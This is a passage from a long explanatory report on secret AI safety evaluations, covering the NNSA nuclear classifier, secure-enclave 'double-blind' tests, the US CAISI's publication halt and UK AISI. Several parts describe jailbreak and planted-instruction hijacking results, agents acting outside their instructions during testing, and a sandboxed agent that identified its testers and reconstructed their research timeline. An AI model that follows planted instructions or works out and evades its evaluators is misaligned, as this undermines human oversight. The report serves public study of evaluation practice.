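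Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It refined the classifier over several rounds and doesn't say whether the published figures come from fresh prompts or from ones already used for refining. If they come from old prompts, they probably overstate the classifier's accuracy. NNSA wrote the indicators and checked the labels, so the score measures how closely the classifier matches the agency's judgement. If the agency had overlooked some route to a weapon, the classifier would probably overlook it too, and its score would not drop.

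Anthropic then ran the classifier experimentally on a portion of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these errors with a second tool, which has more context because it reviews several flagged conversations together.

Anthropic says that the classifier also caught genuinely concerning content. Its only example comes from its own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know the classifier was running. This is a fair blind test, and a better one than the synthetic prompts, but it doesn't show that the classifier has ever caught a real would-be proliferator. Anthropic gave no detection rate for live traffic. Calculating one would be hard because someone would have to search the unflagged conversations for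 dangerous ones.

### Objections and replies

The public still can't tell whether Claude had any dangerous knowledge. NNSA wrote a list of indicators, but a careful agency might do that for a harmless model too. The company also had a commercial interest in looking trustworthy to the government. Axios reported that a week before announcing the NNSA partnership, the company had launched another with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies.

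Defenders of the secrecy can reply that even a one-word result is hazardous. A "yes" would point would-be bomb-makers to a particular model, and if the agency published only the reassuring results, people would learn to read its silence as a "yes". This is a good reason to withhold the result for a model that people can still use, but a weaker one once the company has withdrawn the model or fixed the problem. It doesn't justify withholding the number of testers or whether they tested the model without safeguards. It's hard to see what an adversary would gain from knowing these details, as with the words "we judge" in the Iraq white paper.

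Another objection is that a lack of knowledge may not be what stops people from building nuclear weapons. The two physicists of the 1960s managed a design without AI. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who described himself as a below-average physics student, designed a bomb on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. He argued that the government should guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson cite Phillips and Morland when they ask whether governments should focus less on restricting information and more on intervening further downstream. If the real obstacle is material, outsiders have to take it on trust that the classifier guards against a real threat.

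The best reply is in Warren's ruling, where he accepted that knowledge alone doesn't build a bomb but thought it could save time for a country that already had the industry. A filter on Claude doesn't prevent anyone from guarding plutonium, and it costs little by comparison, though users lose some privacy. The classified tests could show whether today's models would save a weapons programme any time, which can't be determined from the public record.

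Some people may also dislike a private company learning what worries the government's weapons experts. Its employees can leave, its computers are a target for spies, and the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover its files. But the agency chose what to release, and Anthropic's account gives no sign that the company received the classified answers. The company may already hold something more sensitive than the list. If Claude had learned how to solve a weapons problem, the knowledge would be in its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Anthropic could have had it without knowing. The tests were a way to check for such knowledge. Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights might be "born secret" if the public could retrieve nuclear information from them. A secure enclave, which runs agreed code on data that its operator can't read, could reduce what each side has to reveal.

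### Other developers

Anthropic offered its approach to other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also belong to it, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Companies that want a similar approach are supposed to work with NNSA, as Anthropic did.

The Frontier Model Forum has a programme on nuclear risks that draws on its member firms and outside specialists. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the forum releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because publication could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. A company could therefore adopt the method without the public hearing of it. Anthropic's offer is not evidence that anyone accepted it. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that it was still working with NNSA on evaluations but gave no end date,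 so its account does not establish whether the tests continued into 2026.

The method would not suit every developer. The classifier runs on the company's own servers, so it has no effect on a model whose weights anyone can download and run elsewhere. Zhang and Henderson think such models need government evaluation most urgently, because a developer can't take back weights it has released. They also doubt that private arrangements with the government will work for more than a handful of large companies. They want the government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and a process that smaller developers can use too.

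## Keeping secrets between tester and developer: the secure enclave trial

The NNSA could ask Claude classified questions because Anthropic let the model run in a top secret environment. Most testers have no such environment, and a developer that trusts a nuclear agency with its model may not trust a small nonprofit. But any serious test of dangerous capabilities involves questions the developer shouldn't see and a model the tester shouldn't be able to copy. The NSA's classified cyber benchmark raises the same problem.

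Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Each side has a private set, the things it wants to hide from the other, and a required set, the things it needs from the other. The problem is mutual when each side's required set overlaps the other's private set. For example, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the owner would rather not hand over. The owner may want to know exactly what the evaluator is doing to its model, which could reveal the test.

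Some test questions are hazardous in themselves. Even harmless ones lose their value if they end up in a model's training data, because the model may then have memorised the answers. A company can cause this by accident if it logs a tester's questions and later trains on the logs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. According to Bucknall and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of a well-known reasoning test because of this worry, and the fully private questions were not used.

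### The usual ways to give a tester access

Evaluators classify access by how much of the model's internals they can see. With black-box access, they send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the reasoning the model writes first. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the weights.

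The level of access affects what a tester can conclude. A model's written-out reasoning can help distinguish a refusal from an inability, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), but black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers also saves a lot of work. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, a tester who can see the probabilities may be able to read that rate directly, while one who sees only answers could ask a hundred times and still have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

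| Arrangement | What the developer exposes | What the tester exposes | What the tester can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access to the developer's servers | Answers, plus any internals it chooses to send | Every question, in plain text | Mainly behaviour |
| Testers on the developer's premises | Possibly everything, but under supervision | Questions and methods, on the developer's computers | Possibly everything, within the developer's rules |
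| Handing over the model | The weights, which the tester or a thief could copy | Only what it chooses to report | Everything, as often as it likes |
| Secure enclave | Some or all of its code | Some or all of its code | Whatever both sides approve beforehand |

Testers with remote access rely on contracts and on the developer's promise not to log their questions. Working on the premises usually gets them closer to the model, but it takes longer and makes them less independent. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, write that outside research on companies' systems typically requires lengthy legal agreements, a secure facility or tight limits on the questions. The people who get the deepest access tend to be close to the developer already, often as its employees. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received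 an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

### How an enclave proves what it ran

A secure enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into a chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The cloud company that owns the machine therefore shouldn't be able to read the contents, even if its engineers take out the memory and inspect it.

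With encryption alone, no one can tell what the program inside is doing. It might be copying the questions and sending them to the developer. Attestation deals with this. As each layer of software loads, the system computes that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs the full set of hashes and sends it to both parties.

Before uploading a secret, each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It can work out the expected hashes by building the software from public source code, or have someone it trusts do so. It also sends the enclave a random number to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. If anything fails to match, the party does not upload its secret.

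### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analysing data without seeing it, tried this with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial as a small pilot. None of the material was secret. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, replaced UK AISI's confidential tests.

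The trial went like this:

1. Anthropic and UK AISI each put their asset on their own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code, and submitted it with rules about what it could use, when it could run and who would get the output.
3. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code and the rules. They could check the enclave through attestation services run by NVIDIA and Microsoft, and a shared log recorded every action.
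4. The servers sent the model and the questions over encrypted channels to an enclave in Microsoft's cloud, on an NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI. The enclave ran the code, sent out the result, deleted what was left and shut down.

Only the researcher who started the run received the result. UK AISI didn't get the weights and Anthropic didn't get the questions, although Beers and Toner point out that Anthropic could read the evaluation code. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture. That was harmless with GPT-2, but a company would want to hide the architecture of its own model.

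Accounts of the running time differ. Beers and Toner say that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and data were in the enclave. Trask and colleagues, who ran the trial, give 28 minutes and 3 seconds for writing, approving and running the computation, with everyone on one call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this was spent moving the files, running the code and delivering the result. Their account is first-hand and more precise, so it is probably the better one. None of these figures is a good guide to how long a real test would take, because a real test has far more than five questions. The 28 minutes are more informative than the 1 minute and 11 seconds because they include approval, which a tester would need again to change the code after seeing the first results.

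### Why a bigger model is harder

The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion weights and fits easily on one processor. The biggest models now have more than a trillion. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. The H100 in these trials holds 80 gigabytes, so a tester would need at least 25 of them just to load a model that size.

Those processors would have to exchange data constantly over encrypted connections. Even if nobody could read the traffic, its timing might reveal something about the model's design, and the 2024 team listed this as an unsolved research problem. The organisations would also need to agree on how to schedule a large job and who would pay for it.

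It isn't clear how much secure enclaves would slow computation. The 2024 team cited a speed loss of less than 5 percent for a processor running as an enclave, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for "significant efficiency improvements" before such methods are viable for frontier models. Both could be right, because a figure for one processor doesn't include the time spent encrypting traffic between dozens of them.

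### Real secrets in 2026

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which both the tester and the developer had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) named OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons and the auditing institute AVERI as partners. The 2024 trial had been useful practice, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that it had not protected actual confidential material.

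The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google doesn't publish. AVERI tested it with MLCommons prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. "Frontier-class" is a generous description of this lightweight model, which ran on a single H100. Three months earlier, a report from the defence think tank RUSI had used Gemini 3.1 Pro as its example of a Google frontier model.

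In 2024 each partner could read all the code that would run. But a company's code for running its own model can contain trade secrets, and a tester's scoring code can reveal what the test is looking for. *Double Blind Evals* addresses this by letting each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so hidden code that calls only them shouldn't be able to either.

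In practice this didn't fully work. Google's code relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it and accepted the test with that limitation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system, because Google's builds include private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues disclose all three problems. The problems matter more together than separately, because an enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, and here the cloud company also owned the model. In 2024 the host was Microsoft, which was neither the tester nor the developer. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". That is too strong, but Google would have had to subvert its own system to see them, which is still much better protection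 than sending the prompts in plain text.

The public technical report shows that the method can run, but it does not include Gemini's scores. NIST, the US government's standards institute, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

### What the proof leaves out

An attestation report can show that the agreed code ran, but not that the questions were good. Five biology questions would be a poor test of a dangerous model in any enclave. Mutual secrecy may also make bad questions harder to catch, because a developer who sees only a score, or nothing at all, can't notice that the answer key is wrong or object to a particular question. The tester therefore needs someone else to review the questions.

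The proof also doesn't show that the developer later released the same model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company has a reason to switch versions if the one that does best in an audit isn't the one that sells best. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it. A hash of the weights could serve as the identifier, but customers use the released model through the company's servers, so those servers would also have to prove which weights they were running. Some researchers are trying to detect changes in the weights from a model's answers alone, and *Frontier AI Auditing* says the limits of these techniques need more study.

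The protection also depends on the chip. In 2025 researchers defeated the newest enclave protections of all three major chip makers with a cheap device attached to a computer's memory, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, which most criminals lack but the company that runs the data centre could have.

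In OpenMined's projects up to 2025, the model's owner could also reject any proposed question or computation. Beers and Toner think legislation may be needed for important research that companies would rather avoid. A further obstacle for classified tests is that an enclave in a commercial cloud isn't automatically a classified environment, however good the encryption.

### Custody and insiders

Most testing still happens without enclaves, so it matters who looks after the model and who can reach it. A version without safeguards is especially attractive to thieves because they don't have to trick it into helping. The RUSI report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of outside testing, including theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental exposure, and access that continues after the test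 is over. It recommends controls familiar to intelligence agencies, such as need-to-know restrictions and time limits on access.

Google supported that project and, as a developer, has an interest in strict rules for outsiders. The study also leaves out government testers, who have the same problem. UK AISI, which publishes many of its findings, announced on 1 October 2026 that it had recently changed the security of its frontier evaluations and still had work to do.

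Vetting is the traditional defence against insiders, but investigators sometimes misjudge people. The need-to-know rule limits the damage when they do, because a dishonest employee can leak only the information he has access to. A secure enclave applies the same idea to a computer's administrators, who can run the machine but cannot read the data inside the enclave.

However, people also talk about their work. In October 2026 US prosecutors announced that they had charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly planting an audio recorder in a company conference room. OpenAI found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television and hidden in toilet paper, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The FBI says a camera installed afterwards filmed him checking behind the television, in a room he was not authorised to enter. Prosecutors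 say staff often discussed confidential matters there, including the company's dealings with government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

These are allegations. Officials said the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, but AP notes that the criminal complaint doesn't explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, better protection for the weights would not have helped, because the recorder was meant to capture conversation. Staff who discuss a secret evaluation in a room that is being recorded could reveal which questions worried the testers and how the model answered them, even if the test itself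 ran in a perfectly secure enclave.

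## The US civilian testing centre and the halt to its public reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that plans to use OpenMined's software, is a small civilian office in the Commerce Department. By 2026 it was the main US government body testing AI models before release. It also published some of its findings, which the security agencies rarely do. In June 2026, according to unnamed sources, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing them.

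### How a standards office came to test for weapons

The Biden administration created the office in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute had no power to block a release.

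President Biden's two-track National Security Memorandum of October 2024 assigned the unclassified tests to the institute. Most of the government's experts on bombs and pathogens worked outside the institute, so on 20 November 2024 it announced a taskforce that it would chair, called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS).

The taskforce's first members were the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Energy Department brought ten of its national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, according to its own version of the announcement (2024). The members agreed to develop tests and assess risks together, and to lend one another experts and equipment.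 By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping "safety" from its title. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the centre continued its security testing, and its remit is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to its NIST page, which is titled with its present name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

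Under the same remit, staff are to compare American models with those of "adversaries" and help ensure US dominance of international standards. An office with both duties has a motive to find that American models are better. That makes it more important that outsiders can check its measurements, though it doesn't mean the measurements are wrong.

### What the companies agreed to

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the government test models before and after public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

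Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may join an evaluation, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. A company deals mainly with one civilian office, but staff from non-civilian agencies may also see its model.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST's wording only allows for it, and CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. The announcement leaves the division of labour open, though CAISI could plausibly arrange access and run the ordinary tests while a cleared team from another agency runs the classified ones.

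The public has seen reports on only a few of the 40 or so evaluations. When CAISI tests an unreleased American model, only the developer and the participating agencies can learn the result, so no one else is in a position to notice a mistake. CAISI has been more open about Chinese models because the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to publish evaluations of them.

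### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's report of 30 September 2025 on the Chinese developer DeepSeek gives a good idea of what publication made possible. Its staff ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of these tests were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results:

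| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow planted malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | With a common trick, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models |
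| Propaganda | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The jailbreaking result is the easiest to interpret because it gives both rates. The hijacking result gives only a ratio, so DeepSeek's models could have followed planted instructions 12 percent of the time compared with 1 percent for the American models, or 60 percent compared with 5 percent. A company choosing a model for its email system would want to know the actual rates, and would have to look for them in the full report.

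The cost finding has a different weakness. The summary's heading is that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable US models, but the evidence under it covers only one US model. The other three US models may have cost more or less than DeepSeek's. Readers can see this without access to CAISI's data.

Lutnick went well beyond the measurements when he announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) repeated the report's phrase "adversary AI". Because CAISI had published its figures, readers could separate them from Lutnick's conclusions, which they couldn't do with the Iraq white paper.

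They could also rerun some of the tests. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a laboratory with enough processors can run them on the public benchmarks, though not the private ones, and compare scores.

CAISI's next report on DeepSeek, released on 1 May 2026, covered the new DeepSeek V4 Pro. Before relying on its own scores, CAISI reproduced the company's published result on a science test to rule out errors in its set-up. NIST put the American lead over Chinese models at roughly eight months.

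### The instruction to stop

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt in June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order that gave the NSA a role in a classified cyber benchmark. The Hindustan Times carried the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its main claims come from unnamed people "familiar with the matter", who said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies internally.

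The sources also said that White House officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the three company agreements. Removing it could not have made the agreements secret, because Nextgov/FCW and others had already reported them. It is also hard to confirm from the outside whether the announcement was taken down. A list of AI news on NIST's website in mid-November omitted it, but the list also omitted a July report that another NIST page still featured.

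Some officials saw the halt as a struggle over who would control testing. They said Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and that others resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. She did not deny the halt or give a reason for it.

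CAISI was in a weak position to resist. In April, within days of the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns starting as the centre's head, the White House had asked him to resign. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

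### For and against the halt

Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to count for more in model evaluation, but the Journal's article doesn't give their argument for stopping the public reports. The government was about to decide in secret which models had dangerous cyber skills, so they could reasonably have argued that if CAISI kept publishing cyber scores, readers might work out roughly where the secret threshold lay or notice that two agencies disagreed. A foreign intelligence service could also use scores for American models with their safeguards off to identify which ones were most worth stealing.

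This argument is fairly strong for American models but weak for Chinese models whose weights are public, because Beijing can test those itself and withholding the American results hides nothing from it. CAISI could have omitted or delayed the comparison scores for American models and still told American companies that a model they were considering was easy to hijack. A temporary pause to work out rules on what to publish would be defensible. The Journal's sources gave no end date for the pause, saying only that it would last until work on the order was complete.

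OpenAI defended CAISI, discussing the centre's importance with administration officials and publicly calling for it to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the unit could do sophisticated testing and already had relationships with the leading companies. In May, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had called CAISI the "right institutional home" for this work.

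The companies have their own reasons for this view. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, while analysts told the Journal that national-security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing would delay models no matter who ran it. The companies may still be right about CAISI's competence, but their support for CAISI does not imply support for publication, because a developer can be happy with a tester that keeps its results private.

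Researchers stood to lose more from the halt. As a civilian body, CAISI could share its findings with the public and other scientists, and analysts told the Journal that this would probably not continue if security agencies gained more control. CAISI has also shared tests, releasing 285 hacking challenges that other testers can use. The United States belongs to an international network of testing institutes, which finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

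### CAISI publishes again

The halt on model assessments didn't last long. On 17 July 2026 CAISI released a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had made public a month earlier. According to NIST's summary of the report, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

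The full report is more detailed than anything in the DeepSeek summary. These are some of the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), in percent:

| Test | Available to outsiders? | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | Yes | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
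| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

Readers can check some of these figures themselves. GLM-5.2 solved 75.3 percent of the 489 problems in CAISI's version of SWE-Bench Verified. The standard error, which measures how much such a result would vary by chance, is the square root of 0.753 × 0.247 ÷ 489. That is about 0.0195, or 2.0 percentage points, which matches the table.

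The table also bears on Z.ai's claim that its model, GLM-5.2, ranked between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI's scores put GLM-5.2 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on the public software test and 19 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's private test. The gap may be larger on PortBench because GLM-5.2's training data included some of the public problems, or because PortBench tests a different skill. Z.ai can't easily dispute the result because it can't see PortBench.

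CAISI combines its tests into a single capability score, on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. For example, 400 more points would raise a model's chance from even to odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. Estimates such as "eight months behind" come from plotting these scores against release dates. These estimates depend on which tests CAISI includes, so it matters that CAISI names them.

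CAISI staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. For the capability tests, they used versions of the American models with the outer layer of safeguards, such as filters, switched off. Outsiders can therefore repeat much of the work on GLM-5.2, but not the comparison with the American models under the same conditions. CAISI also discloses that its private biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right, so a detailed but invented procedure would look as dangerous on the test as a real one.

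Some results favoured the Chinese model. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, while DeepSeek had done much worse the year before. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, it refused none of them.

On 23 July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The same page lists GLM-5.2 at 24 percent, compared with 21.4 percent in CAISI's report six days earlier, and doesn't explain the difference. The two teams may have used different settings, and the Kimi K3 results are preliminary. The difference doesn't change the ranking, but outsiders can question a discrepancy of that size only when both scores are public.

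### What is still missing

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August 2026 to ask why the administration had blocked CAISI's assessments and removed documents about the company agreements (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had specifically called for.

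The reports support him on this. An evaluation that NIST released in December 2025 still included a "CCP alignment score", the average share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. The GLM-5.2 report has chapters on general capability, cyber skills, hijacking and safeguards, but none on censorship. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber skills. It's difficult to think of a security reason for leaving censorship out. Knowing that a chatbot avoids certain subjects doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and Chinese officials already know what their own models avoid. CAISI may have dropped the test because it was short of staff or its priorities changed, but it never had to explain because the plan only required it to publish "as appropriate".

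Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. He wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both Burns and his successor, Chris Fall, though elsewhere in the letter he says Fall resigned in July, three months into the job. The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, has been running CAISI as acting director.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Taken literally, this is too broad. In October the centre issued guidance with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on how to handle AI agents that act outside their instructions during testing. Two weeks after the Associated Press article, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide to public comment until 22 February. ("Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they could manage without it.)

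But the article is right about assessments of particular models, which are the most important kind of report. NIST's news list in mid-November showed none later than the one on Kimi K3. So CAISI was still telling the public how to test models, but had apparently published no new test results for almost four months.

Some results now reach the public through a partner. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions cover work that could be harmless or dangerous. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve either purpose. Scale keeps the test data private so that developers can't train on it, but it published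 the overall findings, which is close to what critics of the halt wanted from CAISI.

### "Super intelligence" and the move towards the White House

In late September 2026 Trump signed an order directing the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" wherever the law allows. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) gives the order's title as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The NSA (2026) used the new name in a notice of 20 October, and NIST's page for the centre confirms it.

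So far, only the term has changed. The order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, and it asks officials to propose a possible new definition within 60 days, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so a foreign reader of an American document about an "SI incident" could easily think something much stranger had happened than an ordinary AI agent breaking its rules.

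On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had himself invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, before the halt.

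In November two former officials, again speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Defenders of the arrangement think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has $10 million a year and would benefit from both. Critics fear that officials might soften its findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

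The critics' fear is hard to test because the reporting line is informal. If the White House asked the centre to change an assessment, there might be no formal record of the request. If it asked the centre not to publish an assessment, outsiders might never learn that the assessment existed.

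## The UK AI Security Institute: government tests with published results

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does much the same work as CAISI, but it kept publishing results about named American models throughout 2026. Some of these results embarrassed the developers and, in one case, the institute. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, and is not a regulator.

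### Civilians with a link to GCHQ

The institute's closest security partner is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. The NCSC helped review the defences of UK AISI's hardest simulated network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). When the test results came out, UK AISI reported what the models had done and the NCSC told organisations how to protect themselves. This division of work is sensible, but the NCSC can't independently check a test it helped to design. The published record doesn't show what else the institute passes to GCHQ.

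UK AISI gets access to models by agreement with their developers. It calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. Developers let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with cyberattacks. For one test, OpenAI also let it read GPT-6 Astra's full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

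Pistillo and Stix guessed that UK AISI marks developers' information "official-sensitive-commercial". If they are right, a leak should do moderate damage at most. "Sensitive" means the information is not for release and would interest hostile readers, and "commercial" means a leak could hurt a business. The next level up, Secret, requires dedicated secure networks. Officials may still be able to refuse a freedom of information request for the material, because British law has a national security exemption.

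The institute also limits access case by case, applying the need-to-know rule without classifying the material. When it investigated an incident in its own tests with Anthropic, a small number of researchers at both organisations could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

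A model under test can also learn information its testers want to keep secret. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was running the test and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### The zoning proposal

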